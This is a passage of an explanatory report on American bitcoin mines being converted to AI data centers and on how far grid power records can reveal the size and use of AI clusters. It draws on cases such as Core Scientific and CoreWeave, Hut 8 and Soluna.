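# Bitcoin mines converted to AI data centers, and what their power records can show

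## Why is electrical power used to judge the size of an AI cluster?

Bitcoin mines and AI data centers are both buildings full of computers that use large amounts of electricity and give off large amounts of heat. Since 2024, some American mining companies have been replacing their mining machines with data-center equipment for AI customers. Their main asset is the large grid connection they already have, which AI developers find hard to get quickly.

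An AI cluster is a group of AI chips that share a fast network and can work on one job together. Outsiders seldom know how many chips a cluster has, so they tend to describe its size in megawatts (MW), the usual unit of electrical power for large sites. A hundred megawatts is roughly what 80,000 US households need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. But a megawatt figure includes the computers' power use regardless of what they are doing. Most of the documented evidence on converted mines comes from the United States, especially Texas, whose rules do not apply elsewhere.

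### What the computers do

Bitcoin records transactions in a shared ledger, the blockchain, which has no central bookkeeper. Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions. A mining machine runs the batch and an arbitrary number through a fixed formula (a hash function) and checks whether the result is below a target value. If not, the machine changes the number and tries again. The first miner to find a low enough result earns new bitcoin. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's expected income depends on its hash rate, the number of attempts it makes per second.

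Bitcoin mines use ASIC miners, named for the "application-specific integrated circuit" inside them. This chip can only compute bitcoin's hash function, so it cannot run an AI model. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for grid engineers, describes a typical mine as thousands of these units in a warehouse or in containers, with as little other equipment as the owner can manage. Mining turns electricity into money at a thin margin, and equipment that does not compute hashes only adds to the owner's costs.

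Training produces an AI model, which consists largely of parameters, often billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. In each step, the chips run examples through the model to get predictions, measure the errors, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to them, and adjust the parameters slightly. A large run repeats this across thousands of chips that must stay synchronized. If one machine fails, the run stops and restarts from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

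Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Training and inference both use AI accelerators, chips that perform a large number of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Software can switch the same accelerators between training and inference.

Conventional cloud work covers the rest of what data centers do for customers, such as storing files and running databases, websites and company software. It relies mainly on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips also found in ordinary computers, and on hard drives. The hardware overlaps somewhat with that used for AI, since Meier and colleagues list some GPUs in traditional data centers too. A 100 MW AI site could be used for either training or inference, because ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency research group,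 puts training clusters at 100 MW to several gigawatts and inference clusters anywhere from under 1 MW to over 100 MW.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Before a large site can draw power, the utility or grid operator studies how the new demand would affect the grid, the parties sign an agreement, and somebody builds the lines and transformers. Together, these steps make up the interconnection, which gives the site the right to draw power up to a stated maximum. This maximum is the site's contracted power, which companies often call gross power in their announcements. Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues observe in *Characterizing Large Loads* (2025) that most large sites rarely run at their full rated capacity and that many take several years to build up to it.

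Power arrives at a substation on a high-voltage transmission line, and a transformer there lowers the voltage for distribution around the site. Meier and colleagues give 34.5 kilovolts as an example for a mine and 11 to 15 kilovolts for a conventional data center. Smaller transformers near the computers lower the voltage again, to roughly 400 volts. In a mine, the power then goes more or less directly to each mining machine's own power supply.

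A data center usually has more equipment than a mine between the grid and its computers. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) power the computers for the first minutes of an outage, until backup generators take over. Power supplies in the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, convert alternating current to direct current at about 54 volts. Most mines have neither the batteries nor the generators. Some AI training centers also omit batteries for their computers, because a training run can resume from a saved checkpoint and the lost progress costs less than the equipment.

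Some of the electricity never reaches a chip. Cooling takes a share, and so do losses in the transformers and power supplies. What does reach the computing equipment is the IT power. Engineers express the relation between the two as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

At a PUE of 1, all of a site's power would go to the computers. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and an average of 1.09 for Google's own sites, while some miners in their survey reported about 1.04. At those ratios, a site that draws 100 MW would have about 64, 92 or 96 MW for computing. These figures are approximate because PUE is normally a yearly average, and cooling takes more power on a hot afternoon.

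At many sites, a host owns the building and the power supply, and a tenant installs and runs the computers. These sites have another power figure, billable power, which is the capacity the host has delivered to the tenant and charges for. Billable power can grow hall by hall over a year or two while contracted power stays the same, so accurate documents may give three quite different megawatt figures for one site. The host and tenant also know different things about the site. Meier and colleagues point out that in a shared facility the customer runs the workload and so sets the electricity demand. The host holds the grid contract and may know little about what the chips are computing.

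### Why register large clusters, and why start from power?

People who want international limits on advanced AI make the most demanding case for a registry. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of accelerators, so an agreement to restrict or supervise training depends on knowing where those accelerators are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. They expect that owners will declare most existing capacity when an agreement starts, bringing it under supervision, and that detection will be used to find whatever stays hidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require everyone with a cluster above a set size to declare it to their national authorities, who could then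 compare the declarations with records of where chips had gone.

Grid regulators have a more immediate concern, which is that large computing sites can destabilize the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate power grid in the United States. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of July 16, refers to multiple disturbances in which these sites caused or worsened instability. Grid operators care less about whether the computers were training a model than about whether several hundred megawatts of demand might disappear in a second.

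Another question is who uses how much energy and who pays for it. Published estimates of the energy used by a single language model query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which proposes that Congress require reporting that separates training from inference. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, began voluntary pilot studies in March and had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA 2026). In April the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a reply in which the agency told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey. Operators may resist. In 2024 the agency tried to survey cryptocurrency miners under emergency powers but stopped after two mining companies sued, as the journalist Laila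 Kearney recounts.

Power is a useful starting point partly because it is hard to hide. One H100 GPU draws about 700 watts, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of 10,000 draws about 10 MW. A site of that size needs heavy electrical equipment and a way to remove heat, usually cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's test of a program that looks for data centers in such images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all those below 10 MW, though there were only four of them.

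Grid connections are also slow to build. Data Center Frontier's *Policy Shock* describes waits of several years for firm grid capacity in the busiest US markets, so applications and studies for a large new site exist long before the first server arrives. The same article reports that developers increasingly plan to generate power on site. This weakens the argument somewhat, because a utility's records may not show electricity that a campus generates itself.

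Much of the information about power use already exists because utilities meter and bill their large customers, whereas nobody keeps a comparable public record of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of data centers, which concentrates on the largest and most visible, accounted for 15% of the chips. Power records could help locate chips whose owners are known but whose locations are not.

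Power records are better for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, points out that chips without enough power cannot be taking part in a large training run, and that measuring a site's power draw is a fairly unintrusive way to check. If there are no generators on site, a low reading is therefore strong evidence against such a run, while a high reading shows only that something is running.

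### Thresholds in megawatts and thresholds in chips

Grid regulators are developing the closest thing to a national register of large computing sites in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards under FERC's supervision, and the July order required it to submit rules for "computational load", including criteria for registration, by December 31, 2026. In August, NERC (2026) posted revised plans for two new kinds of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the draft standards apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel (2026) reported on December 2 in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC had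 submitted its proposal to FERC in November. FERC must still approve it.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, announced its own registry in July. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that the registry would record the location and service area of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, and whether they have their own power supply. From June 2027, PJM would use the list to decide whose power to cut first in a shortage. Aton does not mention the type of computing among the details recorded. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT already treats a stand-alone site of 75 MW or more as a large load.

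Proposals to regulate AI specifically set their thresholds by computing capacity instead, and those thresholds are far lower. Among the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Two others would require licenses starting at 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). All three remain proposals. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly the load of a single conventional server rack, so a register with a 50 MW threshold would not include them. Power records can only help with large clusters. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed something closer to an AI register, a rule that would have required operators of large computing clusters to report to the department, as Longterm Wiki summarizes. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that proposal in January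 2025.

Power alone can mislead even for large sites. Suppose two sites in the same county each have 100 MW of contracted power from the same transmission line. One has containers with tens of thousands of mining machines, and the other has halls of AI accelerators. Both are well above the 50 MW threshold, and both count as computational load. NERC (2026), in an alert to the industry, gives AI training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers as examples of that category. The mine may even deliver more power to its computers because its PUE is lower. But it has no AI capacity, and an analyst who used only megawatts would credit it with a cluster as big as its neighbor's.

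Mines are common enough for this confusion to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. Other industries with heavy, steady demand cause similar confusion. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. Companies are already converting bitcoin mines openly, for commercial reasons, and the sites keep their grid connections.

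## How is a bitcoin mine turned into an AI data center?

To turn a bitcoin mine into an AI data center, the owner keeps the land, the substation, the transmission connection and the right to draw a stated amount of power. The owner replaces the mining machines with AI accelerators and installs the cooling, backup power and network equipment that accelerators need. The owner often replaces the building too, since many mines are plain warehouses or rows of containers.

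### From mining machines to AI racks

The high-voltage equipment is the easiest part to reuse. A transformer that lowers transmission voltage for mining machines can do the same for AI servers. In *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, an analysis for the data-center certifier Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) names land zoned for industrial use and plenty of cheap power as assets that miners brought to the AI business.

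Conversion starts with removing the mining machines, which may not belong to the site's owner. In November 2026 Hut 8, a mining company, told American Bitcoin, a miner it controls, to remove machines using about 200 MW. American Bitcoin has 45 days to leave, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an automated summary of company filings. American Bitcoin expects about $243 million in return, most of it in monthly payments over three years. Hut 8 is therefore paying roughly $1.2 million per megawatt to free the power, before any construction. American Bitcoin keeps the machines and can move them to places with cheaper electricity, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). Their power use may then appear in another site's records.

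The next step is to install racks, which many mines don't have. Analysys Mason (2026), a technology consultancy, puts a rack in a conventional data center at 5 to 20 kilowatts (kW) and a rack of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators at up to 142 kW. At that density, 20 MW of computing fits into about 140 racks, whereas at 10 kW per rack it would need 2,000. Smolaks reports that Nvidia intends to ship even denser systems, using more than 500 kW per rack, by the end of 2027. The main difficulty is therefore usually supplying enough power to each rack and removing the heat, rather than finding floor space.

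The mine's low-voltage wiring, which feeds alternating current to thousands of small machines, is of little use for powering AI racks. For the densest racks, designers are moving to direct current at 400 or 800 volts. Nvidia's 800-volt design carries 85% more power through a conductor of the same size, according to Meier and colleagues.

Cooling usually has to change as well. Mines cool their machines with fans or sometimes liquid. Current AI racks need coolant piped directly to the chips, which requires pumps, heat exchangers and outdoor equipment to release the heat. Estimates differ on where air cooling stops being enough. *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, sets the limit at about 100 kW per rack, while *From Bitcoin to AI*, from the analyst firm Creative Strategies, says liquid becomes necessary above 30 to 40 kW.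 A GB300 rack exceeds both figures. The extra cooling raises the site's PUE, so a converted site may have less power for its computers than the mine had.

A company renting AI servers usually wants a guarantee of continuous service, so the converter also adds the spare cooling units, batteries and generators that most mines lack. The batteries need to last only a few minutes; Meier and colleagues give one to two minutes as typical for the largest data centers and five for shared ones. Applied Digital, a mining company that built an AI campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, designed its first hall with two separate utility feeds and 360,000 gallons of stored chilled water, which would keep the cooling going in an outage.

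A mine needs very little bandwidth because its machines exchange only small messages with the rest of the bitcoin network. An AI site needs high-capacity fiber to bring in data and serve users, as well as a fast network between the accelerators inside the building.

Because so much has to be replaced, the owner must decide whether the old building is worth keeping. In *Converting a bitcoin data center into an AI-focused data center*, written for the engineering consultancy Ramboll, Eisenband (2024) considers conversion possible but expects it to need significant investment, because a typical mine lacks the necessary building reliability, backup power and cooling. Creative Strategies says that refitting a mine's cooling is often nearly as expensive and complex as building on an empty site. If that is right, a conversion mostly saves time on the grid connection and saves little on construction.

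Few public figures exist for the cost of conversion, and they do not all cover the same things. In November 2025 the miner Bitfarms signed a $128 million agreement with a data-center supplier to convert its 18 MW mine in Washington state, according to an article reposted by CARNM, a commercial real-estate association in New Mexico. If that sum covers the whole job, the cost is about $7 million per megawatt. Analysys Mason estimates that companies specializing in GPU rental build data centers for roughly half as much per megawatt as conventional cloud providers, partly because dense racks need less building space.

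Construction can be quick once a site has power. Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year lease with an AI developer on December 1 and aims to finish the data center in the second quarter of 2027, at most seven months later. The target is ambitious for the company's first in-house AI build. Applied Digital planned its 250 MW Ellendale campus in two stages, with 100 MW ready in late 2025 and another 150 MW in mid-2026.

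### Why miners convert

Mining pays less than it used to. The bitcoin network halves the reward for each new batch of transactions about every four years, and in April 2024 the reward fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin. A miner with the same share of the network's computing then earned half as many new coins for the same electricity, which makes up almost all of a mine's running costs. A rising bitcoin price made up for the halving for a while. The price reached about $124,000 in October 2025, but by early 2026 it had fallen to around $70,000, which CARNM describes as below the cost of mining a coin. On December 3, 2026, it was near $56,000.

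AI leases offer steadier income than bitcoin mining because the rent does not depend on the price of bitcoin. Hut 8's new lease for about 200 MW is worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, or about $2 million per megawatt per year. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) describes it as a triple-net lease, under which the tenant also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance. Hut 8 therefore expects to keep nearly all of the rent as operating income, about $400 million a year, though it still has to pay for the building.

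Comparisons of AI hosting income with mining income come mainly from people with a financial interest in the answer. CoinShares, which sells cryptocurrency investments, estimates that AI hosting returns about three times as much per megawatt as mining. Ben Gagnon, the chief executive of Bitfarms, said the company's 18 MW site in Washington could earn more net operating income than the whole company had ever made from mining, although the site was less than 1% of the power the company could develop. Both claims are forecasts, but miners have acted on similar ones. *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026) reports that Gagnon decided in late 2023 that Bitfarms' power supplies were worth more than its mining business. The company is now becoming Keel Infrastructure.

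AI companies pay this much largely because new grid connections take so long. In September 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had connection requests from large sites totalling 438,000 MW, and nearly 90% of that was still under study, according to *Soluna's 166 MW ERCOT 'Base Load' Win* (Raman, 2026). The miner Soluna already had a place in line for its Kati campus in southern Texas, and ERCOT conditionally exempted the campus's full 166 MW from further reliability studies. An AI developer that leases from such a company can avoid much of the wait. In September 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley counted about 6,300 MW of large mining sites in operation and another 2,500 MW under construction.

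Some miners are also buying power plants. MARA, one of the largest miners, has bought the 505 MW Long Ridge plant, in the region where PJM runs the grid.

### What makes a mine a poor candidate

Miners chose their sites for cheap power, with little regard for distance from customers or network hubs. Many are in places with few other data centers, where good fiber may be expensive to install and specialist staff hard to find. Distance matters less for training than for services that must respond quickly to users. A remote mine with a weak fiber connection may therefore be worth converting for a training customer, even if it is useless to a cloud provider.

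Other mines can't be converted because of their size or a lack of money. Miners have to borrow or raise large sums before they collect any rent, and the firm WiseGuy Reports expects some will not have the resources. If they have to clear the building first, they also lose their mining income during the work.

A converted site can then depend on one customer for decades. Lenders have to trust that this customer will still be paying in fifteen years, which is hard to judge for a young AI company. Google agreed to provide a financial backstop for the 15-year base term of an earlier Hut 8 lease, which covers 245 MW at a site named River Bend. Smolaks notes that AI companies' revenue in 2025 was far below the industry's infrastructure spending, and that halls built today may not suit later, denser chips. Smolaks still expects the new buildings to keep their value if AI demand disappoints, because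 they are proper data centers. The mining sheds they replace would be harder to rent out.

### Four kinds of conversion

Companies use the word "conversion" for several different projects, and these look different from outside.

In a refit, the owner removes the mining machines and installs AI equipment in the same building. The Canadian company HIVE is doing this at its mine in Boden, Sweden, one of the documented cases outside the United States. *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller, 2026) describes a refit with liquid cooling for about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs. The site's power draw should fall sharply when HIVE removes the mining machines and recover as it installs the GPUs. The main sign on a satellite image would be new cooling equipment around an old building.

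A company can also build new halls and leave its miners running. Applied Digital still had more than 100 MW of mining when it announced the Ellendale campus. The construction of a large site is easy to see, but the power records may not show a dip because the mining continues. The company's description of itself was also unreliable during this period. Smolaks notes that Applied Digital removed every mention of cryptocurrency from its website in 2024, while the mines were still operating.

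Soluna has arranged a less visible kind of conversion, which moves a mine's power allocation to another building. Soluna (2026) announced on December 3 that it had restructured its partnership with the investor Spring Lane Capital to free power for AI. Soluna can now redirect electricity from two Texas mines, Dorothy 2 and Kati 1, to planned AI buildings nearby without Spring Lane's permission. In return, Spring Lane receives $10 million and shares in the new projects. The Kati campus's 166 MW is split equally between Kati 1, which Soluna finished this year, and a planned expansion. Basis Desk puts the first phase of the AI project there at about 166 MW, so that phase would need the whole allocation, including the mine's 83 MW, and the campus total would stay the same.

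Finally, a company can run mining and AI side by side for years. TeraWulf, whose main campus is at Lake Mariner in New York state, earned about 83% of its revenue from AI and similar leases in the third quarter of 2026. Its mining revenue was 69.5% lower than a year earlier but had not reached zero, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). A single meter at the edge of a shared campus would record only the combined power use, so an analyst would need readings from each building, or an account from the operator, to separate the two.

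One project can pass through several of these stages. A working mine becomes a mixed site when new AI halls open beside it, and the owner may later shut the mine and use its power for more AI halls. Announcements do not always make clear which kind of project is under way. In the same week, Hut 8 ordered the removal of about 200 MW of mining machines and leased about 200 MW of "existing energized" capacity to an AI developer. The matching figures suggest that the AI capacity will replace the mining machines, but Hut 8 has not named the location, the tenant or the utility. It is also not yet publicly known whether the mining buildings will be kept.

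### Converted sites in late 2026

The projects below differ in size by more than a factor of ten. Most of the megawatt figures are for the power supply or the planned project, and none measures how much power AI chips are using.

| Company and site | Power | AI use | Mining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, location undisclosed | About 200 MW | 18-year lease to an unnamed AI developer | Tenant ordered to remove about 200 MW of machines | EconoTimes, Basis Desk |
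| Applied Digital, Ellendale, North Dakota | 250 MW | Halls for CoreWeave | Company still had over 100 MW in 2025 | Smolaks |
| Soluna, Kati, Texas | About 166 MW | Planned | Kati 1's power may move to AI | Basis Desk |
| Soluna, Dorothy 3B, Texas | About 75 MW | Planned | Dorothy 2's power may move to AI | Basis Desk |
| HIVE, Boden, Sweden | About 32 MW | About 2,000 GPUs planned | Mine under conversion | Miller |
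| Bitfarms (Keel), Washington state | 18 MW | GPU rental planned | Company intends to stop mining | CARNM |

The Swedish site shows why the power column is a poor measure of AI capacity. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and uses about 2 kW per GPU, including the rack's other equipment. The 2,000 announced GPUs would therefore use about 4 MW, an eighth of the mine's 32 MW. HIVE may add GPUs later or use the remaining power for something else, but an estimate that assumed all 32 MW went to GPUs would be far too high for the announced project.

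Other companies' progress appears first in their accounts. Cipher Digital, another former bitcoin miner, recorded its first revenue from leasing space for high-performance computing (the industry's usual term for AI hosting) in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). CoinShares had predicted that, at the six listed miners with AI projects announced at the time, mining would fall from about 85% of revenue in 2025 to under 20% by the end of 2026. TeraWulf's third-quarter results fit that forecast. But revenue is an imperfect guide to power use, because a megawatt leased for AI earns more than a megawatt used for mining. A company that gets 83% of its revenue from AI may still use well over 17% of its electricity for bitcoin.

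New owners may convert more mines. The data-center developer AiOnX is paying $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to turn Genesis's sites into AI cloud centers (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*).

### Mines that used GPUs

All of these conversions require new computers. But some cryptocurrencies, unlike bitcoin, have used hash functions that suit GPUs. The most important was Ethereum, whose miners filled warehouses with GPUs until September 2022, when the network switched to proof of stake, in which people validate transactions by pledging coins instead of competing to compute hashes. Miners lost the most profitable use for their GPUs, but could still use them for other work.

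Some owners had already started renting their GPUs to researchers and studios that render computer graphics. CoreWeave began as a GPU mining company and moved into renting out computing power. It now reports more than a gigawatt of active power, according to Analysys Mason.

A change of software alone is the hardest kind of conversion to detect. An owner can stop a mining program and start an AI program on the same chips, in the same building, with the same grid connection. The switch requires no deliveries or building permits, so a record that correctly described the site as a cryptocurrency mine could be wrong the next day.

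Such a switch has practical limits. Mining GPUs work independently, so their owners had little reason to buy the fast networks that link accelerators in a training cluster. Many were also consumer graphics cards with too little memory for large models. Mining GPUs could render images, run small models or do other jobs that split easily into separate pieces. To train a leading AI model, the owner would need new chips and a new network, and installing them would involve most of the visible work of an ordinary conversion. The large American mines now changing hands are mainly bitcoin mines, where even a small AI model needs new hardware.

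CoreWeave outgrew its mining equipment long ago. It now puts its computers in data halls that other former miners build for it, including Applied Digital's in North Dakota and Core Scientific's at a much larger group of sites.

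## What did Core Scientific and CoreWeave agree, and what was built?

Core Scientific agreed to convert bitcoin mines into data centers, and CoreWeave agreed to rent about 590 MW of computing capacity in them and install its own AI chips. By November 2026 Core Scientific was charging for 485 MW, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*. The best-documented site is a former mine in Denton, Texas, which had no AI computing in late 2024 and an estimated 262 MW by July 2026.

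### From bankruptcy to a 590 MW contract

Core Scientific, an Austin company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged in 2024. That year it raised about $1.06 billion by selling convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and repaid $305 million of debt, according to its annual results, published in March 2026. Bitcoin mining still brought in about 95% of its 2024 revenue, and only 5% came from colocation, which means renting out space and power to customers who bring their own computers.

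The contracts came well before the revenue. By late 2024, Core Scientific had agreed to host around 500 MW of AI computing load, Data Center Dynamics reports. It had about 1,200 MW of contracted power across all its sites, according to Sacra's *Securing 1.2 GW Power Capacity*, a machine-written note from a market-research firm. In February 2025, Core Scientific and CoreWeave announced a $1.2 billion expansion at Denton. *Core Scientific and CoreWeave announce $1.2B expansion in Texas* (Jain, 2025) reports that the expansion added 70 MW and brought CoreWeave's total to 590 MW at six locations.

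CoreWeave pays Core Scientific a license fee for the capacity and, separately, the cost of the electricity. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific collected $35.1 million from colocation customers for power and paid out the same amount. It therefore makes its money from the building and the grid connection, and CoreWeave bears the risk of high summer electricity prices.

CoreWeave also paid for most of the early construction. It funded $196.4 million of Core Scientific's $244.5 million in capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, and $226.2 million of $279.2 million in the fourth. Its share dropped to a third in early 2026, when Core Scientific spent more of its own money.

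In March 2026 Core Scientific disclosed that it had overvalued mining assets on its books after committing to demolish them as part of the conversion. The correction cut the stated value of its property at the end of 2024 from $556 million to $433 million. The restated accounts go back to the second quarter of 2024, so the company had decided to demolish some of these assets almost a year before the first AI hall opened at Denton.

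### CoreWeave's failed takeover

In July 2025 CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific, its landlord. Under the merger agreement, which Core Scientific (2025) summarized in its third-quarter results, Core Scientific shareholders would have received 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each of their shares, and no cash. Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* (2025) puts the offer's value at $9 billion when CoreWeave made it.

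CoreWeave wanted the deal mostly for power and savings on rent. Sacra reports that the company expected to gain about 1,300 MW of gross power, with room to add more than 1,000 MW, and to avoid over $10 billion in future lease costs. Some of Core Scientific's investors objected, and Blockspace reports that one of their main complaints concerned how much the AI hosting business could earn in future, although it brought in only $15 million that quarter.

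The deal needed approval from a majority of all outstanding shares, and shareholders rejected it on October 30, 2025. So far their decision looks sensible. CoreWeave's shares closed at $46.40 on November 6, 2026, which would make a Core Scientific share worth $5.73 at the agreed ratio, compared with its actual price of $11.76 that day. However, nobody can know how the combined company's shares would have traded.

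The vote also left the power contracts and the chips with separate companies. The merger would have given both to one company. An outsider who wants to know what a site contains therefore still has to ask at least two companies.

### Megawatts energized and megawatts billed

Core Scientific planned to have 250 MW online for CoreWeave by the end of 2025, Blockspace reports. Whether it met that target depends on what "online" means. On March 2, 2026, the company announced that it had energized about 350 MW. But Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity*, a summary of that day's investor call, reports that it was billing for nearly 200 MW.

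Both figures can be right because a hall has power before the tenant starts paying for it. The host switches on the electrical equipment, tests it together with the cooling, and then hands the hall over. In November Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW and still had roughly 100 MW in testing, which together come close to the full 590 MW. The second phase of its site in Dalton, Georgia, is due by early 2027.

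The capacity Core Scientific billed for grew unevenly. It was 225 MW at the end of March 2026 and 243 MW in early May, when the company released its first-quarter results (Core Scientific, 2026). It then rose to 395 MW by the end of June and 437 MW by mid-July. An estimate of the company's AI capacity made in spring 2026 could have been too low by nearly half within three months.

### New tenants, new power and the end of mining

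In July 2026, Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with a second large tenant, AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, for approximately 530 MW across five sites. The base contracts are worth more than $14 billion, and the partnership could eventually cover up to 2,500 MW. Together with CoreWeave's 590 MW, the agreements brought the company's leased capacity to about 1,100 MW. AMD's leases start in 2027, so all the capacity Core Scientific was billing for in November was leased to CoreWeave.

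AMD's arrival may complicate estimates of what the sites can compute, because an analyst who assumes Nvidia chips throughout could be wrong about half of the leased capacity. AMD also mainly sells chips, so another company may end up running the computers.

Much of the planned growth is at sites that were still mining in 2026, including Pecos in West Texas. Oladimeji (2026), in *Core Scientific Locks in 300MW at Pecos Data Center in Texas*, reported in April that the site had 300 MW of mining capacity and that Core Scientific had secured another 300 MW from the utility. The company was also planning a behind-the-meter power supply, meaning one on its own side of the utility's meter. In May it announced planned expansions of 1,500 MW each at Pecos and in Muskogee, Oklahoma.

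The new utility contract doubled Pecos's contracted power while the site's computers were still mining bitcoin. Anyone tracking only that figure would have recorded a large new AI site well before there was one. If the company later builds its own generators there, the utility's figure could instead be too low.

Rallies gives Pecos's planned customer capacity after an earlier expansion as 200 MW, much less than the 600 MW of gross power reported in April. The figures may describe different stages of the plan, but customer capacity would be lower anyway because gross power also includes cooling and electrical losses.

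Core Scientific kept mining during the conversion, even at a loss. In the first half of 2026, its own mining had revenue of $51.6 million and a gross loss of $29.2 million. The automated summary in BitcoinMiningStock's *Core Scientific, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* gives one reason: the company was mining in "runoff mode" to cover minimum power draw requirements. On this account, mining had become a way to use electricity that the company had to take anyway. The company was even installing some new machines because its old ones were wearing out.

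The loss was also smaller in cash terms than the reported figure, because almost $24 million of the first-half mining costs was depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment the company had already bought. The bitcoin brought in more money than the company spent on electricity to mine it, so running the old machines could still be better than leaving the power unused.

On the results call of November 5, 2026, chief executive Adam Sullivan said the company expected to stop mining by the end of the year. Ehsan calls this a statement of intent, because in the written release the company committed only to repurposing its remaining mines as circumstances allow. By then, mining was a small part of the business. Colocation brought in $215.4 million of the third quarter's $232.9 million in revenue, or about 92%, compared with 18% a year earlier.

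The shift from mining to colocation was further along in revenue than in electricity use. Core Scientific's results list the power costs of colocation and mining separately, which allows a rough comparison. In the table below, mining includes the company's own machines and those it hosted for others.

| Quarter | Power cost, colocation | Power cost, mining | Colocation's share of power cost | Colocation's share of revenue |
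|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $3.5 million | $33.9 million | 9% | 13% |
| Q4 2025 | $6.2 million | $31.3 million | 17% | 39% |
| Q1 2026 | $21.1 million | $30.6 million | 41% | 67% |
| Q2 2026 | $35.1 million | $20.2 million | 63% | 83% |

In the first quarter of 2026, two-thirds of Core Scientific's revenue came from colocation, but mining still accounted for most of the power bill. Each business's share of the bill only approximates its share of electricity use, since prices differ between sites and seasons. The total bill also understates the change. It rose by about half between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the colocation part grew tenfold.

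### Who controls what

Four parties can be involved in a site like Denton. The utility delivers and meters the power. Core Scientific owns the data center, although it leases some of the land from the city. It also holds the power contract and pays for the equipment that connects the site to the grid. CoreWeave owns the AI chips and may rent them to a customer, who decides what to run on them.

*CoreWeave Denton TX*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data-center directory, names OpenAI as the site's likely user. The evidence for OpenAI's involvement is weaker than for Core Scientific's and CoreWeave's, because it rests on a Wall Street Journal report about plans to rent the site's computers to OpenAI, whereas the other two companies have publicly announced their contract.

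The utility knows how much electricity crosses the meter. Core Scientific knows which halls it has handed over and the capacity of each. CoreWeave knows how many chips it has installed and who is renting them. Only CoreWeave's customer can say with confidence whether the chips are training a model or serving users, though CoreWeave might be able to guess from how the customer uses the network.

Under the contracts, Core Scientific has little reason to find out what type of AI work CoreWeave runs. Its fee depends on the capacity it delivers, and CoreWeave covers the power bill whatever the chips are doing. Core Scientific could therefore report accurately on Denton's buildings and electricity without being able to say what type of AI work is done there.

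### Denton's power figures

Core Scientific opened the Denton mine around 2022, beside a gas-fired power plant. Data Center Map's *Core Scientific Denton* lists a 31-acre facility with 125 MW energized and 298 MW available in total. In November 2024 the city council approved measures for a 43-acre expansion, under which the company would convert the whole facility to AI computing. The Real Deal's *Core Scientific to convert Bitcoin mining site to data center* reports that the expansion would add 72 MW and that transmission upgrades would follow between 2027 and 2029.

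Data Center Dynamics reported that Core Scientific would have access to 394 MW for the same project and might spend up to $6.1 billion. The launch was planned for 2027, but the first AI hall was running by the end of May 2025. Epoch AI has tracked the construction since then using satellite images and company disclosures.

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
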